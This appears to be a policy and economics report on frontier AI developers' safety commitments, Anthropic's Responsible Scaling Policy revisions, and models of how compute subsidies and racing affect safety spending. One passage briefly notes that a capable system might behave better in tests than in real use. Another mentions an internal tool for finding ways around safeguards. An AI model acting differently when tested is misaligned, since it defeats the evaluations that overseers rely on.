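Anthropic's earlier policy was much stricter. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (14 May 2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The original version of September 2023 matched levels of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic had to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic added one exception in a footnote to version 2, which remained through version 2.2. Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures.

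Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on many developers. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also thought that listing specific safeguards for future models was too rigid, because neither the tests nor the right protections are known far in advance.

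The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for its own work, and regular Risk Reports, which explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) presented these changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In version 3.1, released on 2 April, it made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

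Critics replied that being free to pause is not the same as promising to. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The commenter argues that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on what others did, it could have written that. The footnote in version 2 did make the old pledge partly conditional, but its exception applied only if a competitor had gone ahead without equivalent safeguards. Outside that case the criticism is fair, because Anthropic could always choose to pause, and the pledge added a duty to do so even when pausing was expensive.

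Anthropic's case is stronger as an argument about what it can credibly promise. If it expected to abandon the pledge once competitors pulled ahead, keeping the pledge would have misled the public. The new reporting duties are also easier to check than a judgement that risk is "acceptable". But they only require Anthropic to describe a danger, not to stop as the old pledge did.

A record should therefore keep the old pledge on its own line, with its exception and its start and end dates. If Anthropic had begun training a dangerous model in January 2026 without adequate safeguards, it would have broken its policy unless the exception applied. The same decision in March would not necessarily have been a violation.

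### Whether the Pentagon dispute caused the change

Version 3.0 appeared during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. The timing is consistent with government pressure having led Anthropic to weaken its policy, but also with at least two other explanations.

Competition is one explanation for the rewrite. About a year earlier, before this dispute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their own commitments depend partly on competitors. The other explanation is that the old policy was becoming harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have brought further duties under the old policy.

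A direct link is also less likely because the dispute was about use restrictions, which Anthropic keeps in a separate usage policy and refused to drop. Still, a company could hold firm on one policy and weaken another, either to keep the government's goodwill or because losing government business had made a pause harder to afford.

Dated drafts would help most to settle whether the Pentagon's first demand caused Anthropic to drop the pledge. If a draft written before the demand already lacked the pledge, the demand did not cause its removal. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set one of its new goals on 19 February, five days before it published version 3.0. This shows that some of the work came before the release, but not when Anthropic decided to drop the pledge.

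Internal papers could show the reasons for the revision. Under the current policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. If there are papers from February 2026 on such an approval or review, they might show whether anyone cited the dispute. A draft contract requiring Anthropic to give up the pledge would be strong evidence of a link, as would consistent accounts from people on both sides of the talks. Without such evidence, the record should list the dispute and the revision as separate events with their dates.

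### How well developers have kept their commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to measure whether companies keep their safety commitments. It scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments made to the Biden White House, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

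The scores measure what companies disclose more directly than what they do. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company could score low because it guards its weights well but keeps the details secret, or score high because it describes its security at length even though its weights are easy to steal.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published policies, all among those 20, so 60 percent of the signatories had published one when METR made its count. Counting documents is reliable, but it cannot show whether a policy is demanding or whether the company follows it.

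The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and none of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to prevent existential harm. Because the experts also judge the quality of a company's plans and research, a developer with modest promises could keep all of them and still get a poor grade.

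Developers sometimes report their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several lapses from the first year of its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed tests. A round that took four months would have broken the old rule but could satisfy the new one, so if a developer meets a growing share of its commitments, that may be partly because they have become easier to meet.

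The current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The first appeared in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. The gap is close to the six-month limit, so whether Anthropic met the requirement depends on the exact dates.

Outside access gives better evidence, though the developer may still control what the public learns. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for a separate study of how fast the company is progressing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

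### How the record goes wrong

People often mistake a goal for a duty. Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments". One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026. Missing the date would not have broken a promise, as long as Anthropic reported the failure.

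Voluntary caution can also be mistaken for a kept promise. When Anthropic postponed training its next model until January, it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay is good evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but it doesn't show that the company fulfilled a duty to delay. Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An outsider could not test that promise, because only the company can know when its beliefs have changed.

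Old versions cause errors too. METR's list of published policies still gives version 2.2 for Anthropic, so anyone copying that entry today would record a pledge to pause that ended in February 2026. Definitions also change. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and revised it again in July. It excluded the case in which AI tools speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same because other sources of progress are slowing.

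Sometimes a developer drops a whole category of risk. OpenAI's first framework covered models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest, but version 2 stopped tracking persuasion as a risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this argument unconvincing. The record should show that OpenAI withdrew this commitment, because a later reader might otherwise assume that OpenAI never made it.

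Some commitments appear only outside the main policy. In Seoul, companies including Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Anthropic did not cancel that promise merely by rewriting its own policy. The White House Accord of September 2026 also contains commitments. Companies may also disclose important facts to investors first. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the company had met the research threshold, so anyone watching only those pages would have missed the news.

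Legal duties need to be listed on their own lines because a company cannot remove them by editing its policy. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets that act and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic also addresses such laws in separate documents.

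Contracts are harder to find because both sides may keep the terms secret. A customer might, for example, require a developer to finish certain tests before delivery or to report incidents within a day. Public agencies can sometimes release a contract on request. If an agency refuses to release a contract with Anthropic, an analyst can ask the company whether its Responsible Scaling Officer reviewed the deal, since its policy requires such a review for major contracts.

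## Testing whether cheaper computing power raises or lowers safety spending

It is hard to tell from documents whether cheaper computing power, or "compute", works against a developer's safety commitments, because a tax exemption for servers or a block of discounted processor-hours usually comes without terms on launch dates or safety tests. The developer buys more compute, then decides how much to use for making its system more capable and how much for making it safer. The effect on the commitments depends on that decision, so an analyst needs a way to predict it.

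Jensen and colleagues built a model that expresses the safety tax, a term they take from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, as a number. They then work out how large that number must be before cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely.

### How the model works

Several developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys compute at the same time as the others and splits it between performance and safety. Two formulas turn compute into results:

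p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xp, Xs | Compute that the developer uses for performance and for safety |
| p | Performance of the system |
| s | Odds that the developer causes no disaster (s = 9 means 9 to 1, or 90 percent) |
| A, B | How productive the developer is at safety work and at performance work |
| α | Percentage rise in s when safety compute grows by 1 percent |
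| β | Percentage rise in p when performance compute grows by 1 percent |
| θ | Percentage fall in s when performance grows by 1 percent and safety compute stays the same |
| r | Price of a unit of compute |
| q | Chance that the developer wins the race |
| d | What a disaster costs the developer, if winning is worth 1 |
| σ | Probability that nobody causes a disaster |

The safety tax, θ, is how much harder systems become to make safe as their performance rises. If θ is zero, performance makes no difference to safety, and if it is negative, stronger systems are safer for the same effort. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low for self-driving cars, since few people would buy a capable car that crashes. The same could hold for AI models whose business customers pay more for safety, as in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. But θ also depends on what the system does. A car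 that drives itself in cities as well as on motorways performs better than one limited to motorways, but costs more to make equally safe.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If two developers have performance levels of 60 and 40, their chances are 60 and 40 percent. The winner receives 1 if there is no disaster, and the others receive nothing. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs every developer d. When the probability of disaster is the same whoever wins, a developer's expected payoff is:

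u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

Suppose two evenly matched developers have an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster, a disaster would reduce each developer's payoff by 0.5, and each spends 0.1 on compute. Each developer's expected payoff is then 0.81 × 0.5 − 0.19 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.21.

Competition puts safety under pressure. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains how, though without a full model. A company that speeds up by spending less on safety improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut safety spending too.

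Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. If each developer can cause a disaster on its own, they multiply the developers' chances of avoiding one. A developer that is 90 percent safe and a rival that is 60 percent safe then have a combined 54 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If only the winner can cause a disaster, they average the two safety figures, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. This gives 75 percent in an even race and 84 percent if the safer developer has an 80 percent chance of winning, whereas the figure for independent risks is 54 percent in both cases. This difference affects the later question of whom to subsidise.

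### When a price cut makes systems less safe

Putting the first formula into the second shows how safety depends on the two kinds of compute:

s = (A / B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, it multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). In the exponent, α is the gain from extra safety compute and θβ is the loss from having a stronger system to make safe. For identical developers, a price cut therefore lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that this rule holds for both ways of combining risk.

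One sentence in the paper's introduction states that a higher compute price improves safety when safety responds more to safety spending than to performance spending. The paper's formal claim and equations support the opposite, as does the introduction's next conclusion, that cheaper compute lowers safety if stronger systems are sufficiently harder to make safe. The sentence looks like a slip, and anyone applying the model should use the formal claim.

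If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles the result, and the threshold for θ is 1. Suppose each developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 and doubles both kinds of compute. If θ is 1.5, the exponent is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Since 2^−0.25 is about 0.84, the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1.

| After performance compute doubles | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a safe outcome if safety compute also doubles | 10.7 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
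| The same as a probability (90 percent at the start) | 91.5 percent | 88 percent |
| Growth in safety compute needed to keep the odds at 9 to 1 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |

These calculations hold the split between safety and performance fixed. In the model, developers choose the split, and Jensen and colleagues solve for the equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Their program starts with a guess at the developers' choices, finds each developer's best response to the others, and repeats this until the choices stop changing.

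The equilibrium is easy to work out for two identical developers who face independent risks and lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0). With θ = 1.5 again, a fall of about 53 percent in the price of compute leads each developer to double its performance compute and raise the share of its compute that goes to safety from 22 to 25 percent. The odds fall to 8.1 to 1, a smaller drop than with a fixed split. Each system becomes less safe even though its developer buys 2.3 times as much safety compute and spends about 7 percent more money on safety.

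A larger safety budget is therefore poor evidence that a subsidy did no harm. Commitments to use a fixed share of compute for safety have the same problem. If θ is 1.5, a developer that devotes 20 percent of its compute to safety and then doubles its total compute would have to raise that share to about 25 percent to keep its odds at 9 to 1. It could keep a promise of 20 percent while its system became more dangerous.

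*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge did not cover compute that OpenAI bought later, with or without a subsidy.

The effect also depends on the size of the subsidy. If a 6 percent sales-tax exemption lets each developer buy 6 percent more of both kinds of compute, the odds in the θ = 1.5 example fall from 9:1 to about 8.9:1. This counts as a conflict under the test in the first section, but the effect is small.

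### Whom to subsidise

Most public programmes have limited money and favour some developers over others. In the model, the result then depends on which developers get the support and how much advantage it gives them.

As noted in the first section, a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk of disaster close to zero, provided that a disaster would harm the developers. As the subsidized developer's price for computing power falls, safety at first gets worse unless θ is low, but it improves once the rivals can barely compete. Jensen and colleagues warn that this result depends on the prize being fixed. If the developer also values a stronger system for its own sake, it has a reason to keep improving performance even without a close rival. AI companies earn more from better models, so this warning probably applies to them.

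For smaller subsidies, Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive as the other at performance work, and halve the price of computing power for one or both. With independent risks and a low θ, helping the less productive developer is safer. Both developers are willing to spend on safety, and helping the stronger one would widen the gap and push the weaker one to skimp on safety. With a high θ, helping the more productive developer is safer, because a bigger lead relieves some of the pressure on it. But at the highest values of θ in their example, giving no subsidy is safer still.

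Whether it is safer to subsidise the more careful developer depends on what "careful" means. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. In their example, the careful developer is right about the cost, and its rival wrongly thinks safety is cheap. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better when the rival is wrong by a wide enough margin, but subsidising the rival can be safer when their beliefs are closer together. With independent risks, the rival can cause a disaster without winning, so even a wide gap in beliefs does not guarantee that subsidising the careful developer is better.

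They also consider a developer that is careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In one example, it expects to lose twice as much as its rival, and subsidising the rival is safer at every value of θ they plot. When they make safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidising the careful developer is safer if θ is high enough.

A modest subsidy to the careful developer can backfire because its rival reacts. Suppose the careful developer is 95 percent safe and the rival is 85 percent safe. If their risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 81 percent. A subsidy lets the careful developer reach 96 percent, but the rival cuts corners to keep up and falls to 80 percent, so the combined chance drops to 77 percent. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it feels less pressure and rises to 88 percent. The careful developer is now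 behind, but it dislikes risk and slips only to 94 percent, so the combined chance is 83 percent. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, and the model produces this pattern only for some parameter values.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that falling behind leads people to choose unsafe development. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unlike the participants, companies have boards, lawyers and investors, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

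### The case for backing a careful leader

In two cases, the model supports Amodei's argument for keeping a careful developer in front. In the first, the subsidy is so large that rivals can barely compete. In the second, a rival badly underestimates the cost of safety, and only the winner of the race can do serious damage.

Actual support will probably be too small to make rivals give up. Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement, which lists compute and infrastructure expense of $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Halving that expense would cost a government about $11 billion a year, and Jensen and colleagues describe a halved price as "not extremely large". Tax breaks of a few percent would fall much further short.

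It is also unclear whether the leading developers differ enough in how careful they are for the argument to hold. Experts grading companies for the Future of Life Institute in December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same overall mark. That mark does not measure what either company believes about the cost of safety, but it is no evidence of the very wide gap the argument needs. The winner is also not the only possible danger, because a developer in third place can still lose control of a system or let someone steal it.

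The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more favourable to careful developers. In the model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

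This is consistent with the result that helping a careful developer can backfire. A subsidy makes the careful developer a stronger competitor, which pushes rivals to hurry, while a binding promise to go slowly makes it less threatening. To get the benefit of the promise, a government would have to make it a condition of the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheaper compute in return for a set level of safety.

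In Gan's racing model, one careful developer can lower the risk of catastrophe, but by much less than a common rule would. In the case with a 75 percent risk, each of the three laboratories puts half its compute into capability research. If one cuts that share almost to zero, the level that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule binding all three would achieve.

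Rivals may also respond to restraint by speeding up. In Gan's model, their response to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize for commercial leadership relative to a laboratory's value without it. With three laboratories, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less.

### What changes when the race takes time

Jensen and colleagues let each developer choose only once. In a real race, developers see some of what their rivals do and can change course. The length of the race also affects how much they gain by hurrying.

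Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied how the length of a race affects safety. In their model, unsafe developers work faster but risk losing everything they have gained in a setback. If they work 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, unsafe development spreads when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, even though everyone would be better off developing safely. In a long race, careful strategies do better over much of that range, because income along the way matters more than the final prize. Cheap compute could therefore strengthen the temptation to cut corners if it shortens the race, even where θ is low.

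The effect of a subsidy also depends on what rivals can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies whose internal progress stays hidden and earns no profit until they deploy it after a delay. A rival might then respond to a subsidy announcement long before it can see whether the subsidized company used the compute for performance or safety.

Gan's racing model adds the time needed to learn how to make systems safe. A laboratory that moves more slowly has done more months of safety research by the time it reaches each new level of capability. In this model, public support for safety can also speed up the race, an effect the one-period model leaves out. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept their pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they respond to the lower danger by raising capability research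 from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the productivity improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

Gan assumes that compute grows at a set rate, so he does not test a compute subsidy directly, but his formulas allow a rough estimate. If every laboratory had twice the compute and divided it as before, research would speed up as much as if each had doubled the share it uses for research. In a very close case that Gan calculates, where laboratories use 95 percent of their compute for research, the race lasts 14.6 months instead of 18, and the risk rises from 75 to 81 percent.

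The result depends heavily on how safety research is modeled. In the model, the speed of safety research depends on its share of compute, so doubling total compute speeds up capability research but not safety research. Gan lists this among the model's limits. If extra compute also sped up safety research, as it does in Jensen and colleagues' work, the increase in risk would be smaller and might disappear.

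### What happens when support changes the number of developers

Jensen and colleagues assume that no developer joins or leaves the race. But cheap compute may allow a new company to compete or keep a weak one going. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Support that brings in a third competitor could therefore do far more harm than one would expect from its effect on any one developer's safety budget.

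Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. With few firms, extra resources may improve safety by leaving room to work on both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

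More entry isn't always worse. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the timing of deployment and find that competing companies may launch too early in order to gain an advantage over rivals, or wait too long in order to learn from rivals' experience at no cost. Support for a new entrant could correct excessive waiting but would be likely to worsen a rush.

These results also show that an analyst can misjudge a subsidy by applying only one test. The rule about θ covers only identical developers already in the race. If the support is likely to bring in another developer, the analyst needs to estimate the effect of that entry separately.

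### Where the compute for safety comes from

The test so far treats compute as having two uses. Gan's allocation model adds a third, serving customers. At the start, capability research takes 50 percent of a laboratory's compute, safety 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Any extra compute for safety research has to come from capability research or from serving customers, and the two choices have different effects.

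Moving compute from capability research to safety research delays new systems by about 0.11 months per percentage point, which gives safety research more time, while taking the compute from customers doesn't change the pace of development. Each point taken from capability research reduces total danger by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that would become available once capability research finished.

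Gan compares the choices by how much danger each removes for a given loss of service. In his baseline, capability research should give up some compute if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all compute once that research ends. If they could use more, delaying the end of the research would deprive them of so much service that they would lose less if compute were taken from them now.

The laboratory can raise safety work to about 14.8 percent of its compute while keeping research unchanged and staying within a modest limit on customers' loss of service. This cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing most of the safety work early cuts the risk to 51 percent for the same loss of service, because early knowledge protects every later system. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, early safety work cuts it to 14 percent.

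Anthropic's accounts suggest that compute for extra safety work should come from capability research. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free users. In Gan's model, once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, it is the cheaper source regardless of what customers can use. But the 73 percent includes internal use and free users, so capability research alone may take less than 64 percent.

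The allocation model covers one regulated laboratory and leaves out how rivals would respond. Within those limits, it supports the conclusion that a grant of compute reserved for safety research is worth more early in the race than late, and that the grant does little if the developer then moves its own compute from safety to capability. An analyst therefore needs to know how the developer divides all its compute, both granted and self-funded, between safety and capability.

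### What evidence could measure the safety tax

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so the threshold in the worked example does not show whether cheaper computing power would raise or lower safety spending there. Many models assume that safety work slows development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats safety as a tax on capability and gives governments two options, a complete pause or a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It argued from other industries that strong competition tends to reduce such investment, but noted that the fear of losing users' trust could increase it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

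Even with a good estimate of θ, the claims about whom to subsidise would still need care, because Jensen and colleagues could not prove them in general. They solved the model for many combinations of parameters and checked that the claims held for each one, but an untested combination could be an exception. They describe the results as "robust observations about the model's behavior" and accept that they are not strict mathematical results.

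The rule for identical developers needs less information than it seems to. It compares α with the product θβ, so nobody has to agree on a scale for performance. A laboratory could estimate both with a series of controlled training runs:

- Train a model, give it a set amount of safety work, and measure how often it behaves dangerously in a fixed set of tests.
- Double the compute for performance, repeat the same amount of safety work, and run the tests again. The fall in the odds of safe behaviour gives θβ.
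- Go back to the first model, double its safety compute, and run the tests once more. The rise in the odds gives α.

Suppose the first model's odds are 9 to 1. With twice the performance compute they fall to 5.4 to 1, and with twice the safety compute they rise to 12.7 to 1. The fall, by a factor of about 1.7, is larger than the rise, by a factor of about 1.4, so doubling both would leave the system less safe. The θ = 1.5 example would produce these results. A real study would need several sizes of model, because θ may change as systems become more capable. It would also need thousands of tests for each model if the differences were as small as that between 90 and 88 percent.

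Jensen and colleagues cite an early result from Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as the number of parameters grew. This is some evidence against a high θ, but it concerns harmless answers in conversation. A system that gives harmless answers could still be hard to control when it works alone for days, and a capable system might behave better in tests than in use. Estimates of θ for one danger should therefore not be used for another.

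If a subsidy gives some developers cheaper compute but not other, similar developers, researchers could compare how the two groups' safety spending and test results change over the following year. This would show how companies respond to subsidies, which training runs can't. But the developers that win support may already differ from those that don't, and the subsidy may also change how the unsubsidised group behaves.

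Either kind of study needs figures that developers rarely publish. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but the estimate covers a single week and relies on staff labelling the work as best they could. Gan points out that some safety work also makes models more capable, so even careful labels can be disputed. A government that provides compute could ask developers for these figures before and after the support begins, using the same definitions both times.

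## Testing what a developer loses by keeping its commitment

A developer usually receives subsidized compute whatever it does next, so predicting how the subsidy affects its safety commitments requires a model of the race between developers. The effect of a grant with a deadline for launching a product is easier to judge, because the contract specifies what the developer loses by launching late.

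The test measures how much the support adds to what a developer would lose by honouring a commitment, taking one commitment at a time. It assumes the developer does so at the worst moment, for example when a safety test fails a week before a payment falls due. The total loss includes sales and whatever the developer forfeits under its grants, loans and contracts. Subtracting what it would lose if the support did not exist gives the loss due to the support, as with the June grant in the first section. Money that the developer keeps whether or not it honours the commitment is not a loss, so a large tax exemption may matter less here than a small bonus.

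### A worked case

Suppose a developer has promised to run a thorough safety test before launch and to fix any serious problem it finds. The test has a 40 percent chance of finding one, and the repair would take four months. Each month of delay would cost $50 million in sales, so finding a problem would cost the developer $200 million. Before the test, its expected cost is 40 percent of that, or $80 million.

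A government now offers a $150 million grant installment if the model launches by a date that leaves no time for a repair. A failed test would then cost the developer $350 million, and the expected cost of testing honestly would rise to $140 million. The table compares this offer with two others, in millions of dollars, where zero is the result of launching on time with no support.

| When the government pays the $150 million | Launch on time without testing | Test honestly, on average | Cost of honest testing |
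|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | −80 | 80 |
| If the model launches by the date | +150 | +10 | 140 |
| The same, but safety delays extend the date automatically | +150 | +70 | 80 |
| If the developer completes an independent test | 0 | +70 | A gain of 70 |

The automatic extension removes the whole effect of the deadline, while weaker extensions remove less. If the ministry decides each request individually and the developer expects it to refuse half of them, the expected cost is $110 million. If the extension lasts only two months, a developer that needs four months for the repair still loses the tranche, and the cost stays at $140 million.

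Paying the developer for completing an independent test makes testing profitable as long as the test costs less than $70 million. But the developer earns the tranche even if the test is failed, and a delay would still cost it $200 million in sales, so the payment gives it no extra reason to act on the result. Paying only for a pass at the first attempt would be worse, because a failure would again cost the developer $350 million.

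The deadline raises the cost of short delays by the largest proportion. A one-month repair costs $50 million without the tranche and $200 million with it, four times as much, while the cost of a four-month repair rises by 75%. Once the developer misses the deadline, it has lost the tranche, and each further month costs $50 million, as it would have without the grant. The analyst should therefore test several lengths of delay and check how much spare time the developer has. If it plans to launch five months before the deadline, it can make a four-month repair without losing the tranche.

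A developer can also save money by choosing an easier test. If the easier test would find a serious problem only 10 percent of the time, switching to it lowers the expected cost of testing by $60 million without the tranche and by $105 million with it.

Developers can feel this pressure without any grant. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

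### Why rewarding speed can weaken testing

Anyone can check a launch date, but judging whether a test was thorough takes an expert with access to the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show why rewarding only the part of a job that is easy to measure can be a mistake.

In the model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks. The employer sees only imperfect measures of what that attention produces. Pay has a fixed part and a bonus that rises with measured performance. The worker is willing to put in some effort without a bonus but dislikes working beyond that point.

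The main example is a contractor who remodels a house. The customer can easily measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. If the customer pays a bonus for speed, the contractor concentrates on speed and ignores detail. If the customer penalises speed, the contractor neglects the schedule and works less. With fixed pay, the contractor has no reason to prefer one task over the other, so it follows the customer's wishes and does some of both. Fixed pay is therefore best, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

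The house example is extreme, because any bonus for speed drives out all the careful work. For less extreme cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, and the worker still does some of both, it reduces to:

bonus = B₁ − k · B₂

Here B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work each unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an extra week of launch work (measured) is worth $3 million to the public and an extra week of testing (unmeasured) is worth $4 million. If each week of launch work displaces half a week of testing, the best bonus is $1 million a week instead of $3 million. If it displaces a full week, the best bonus is below zero. If the worker dislikes risk, errors in measuring the launch work move the best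 bonus closer to zero.

Work on one task can also make the other easier, which makes k negative and justifies a larger bonus. An automated test that catches faults early could make a launch both faster and safer. An analyst should therefore ask whether meeting the deadline would take staff, compute or time away from testing.

Construction contracts fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that clauses rewarding timely completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, but surprisingly uncommon in home remodelling, even though delays there are frequent. They acknowledge that this could also be because homeowners often change the design, which would void such clauses. If their own explanation is right, a launch bonus does less harm where the government can check the quality of the safety work.

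The comparison with AI developers is limited because a company can hire more testers, whereas a single contractor has only so many hours. Extra testers may not help, though, if a test takes a month to run. The result also depends on the contractor doing some careful work without a bonus. A developer may test carefully without a bonus to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, but a fixed grant won't persuade a developer to test if it would otherwise skip testing altogether.

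Payment for passing a test can also encourage cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her classes answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. They also find that employers do better when they give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. This suggests paying an AI developer for delivery and paying an outside body a fixed fee for testing. The developer might still press the testers to hurry, but the testers' pay would not depend on the launch date.

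### Terms that make caution expensive

Launch dates are only one of the terms to look for. The examples below are invented. All except the exclusivity example assume a four-month safety delay.

| Term | Example | Loss from keeping the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | $150 million for launching by 30 June | $150 million |
| Installed capacity | $20 million for each data centre that opens by December; two open late | $40 million |
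| User numbers | $60 million for reaching 10 million users by December; the model reaches 7 million | $60 million |
| Money that expires | $90 million of computing credits, spread evenly over a year; four months' worth goes unused | $30 million |
| Exclusivity | An $80 million fee for leaving a cloud supplier whose security falls below the promised standard | $80 million |
| Repayment on delay | $100 million already received, which the developer must repay with 5 percent interest | $105 million |

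A user target can penalise caution even when the launch is on time. A developer that first releases a model to a few thousand people to watch for problems will find it harder to reach 10 million users by December. If a developer has credits that expire, its loss depends on what it may spend them on. It may lose little if it can use them for safety research while a launch is delayed.

Repayment can hurt more than a missed bonus of the same size, because the developer may already have spent the money. A company with $80 million in the bank cannot repay $105 million without borrowing, so keeping its promise could bankrupt it.

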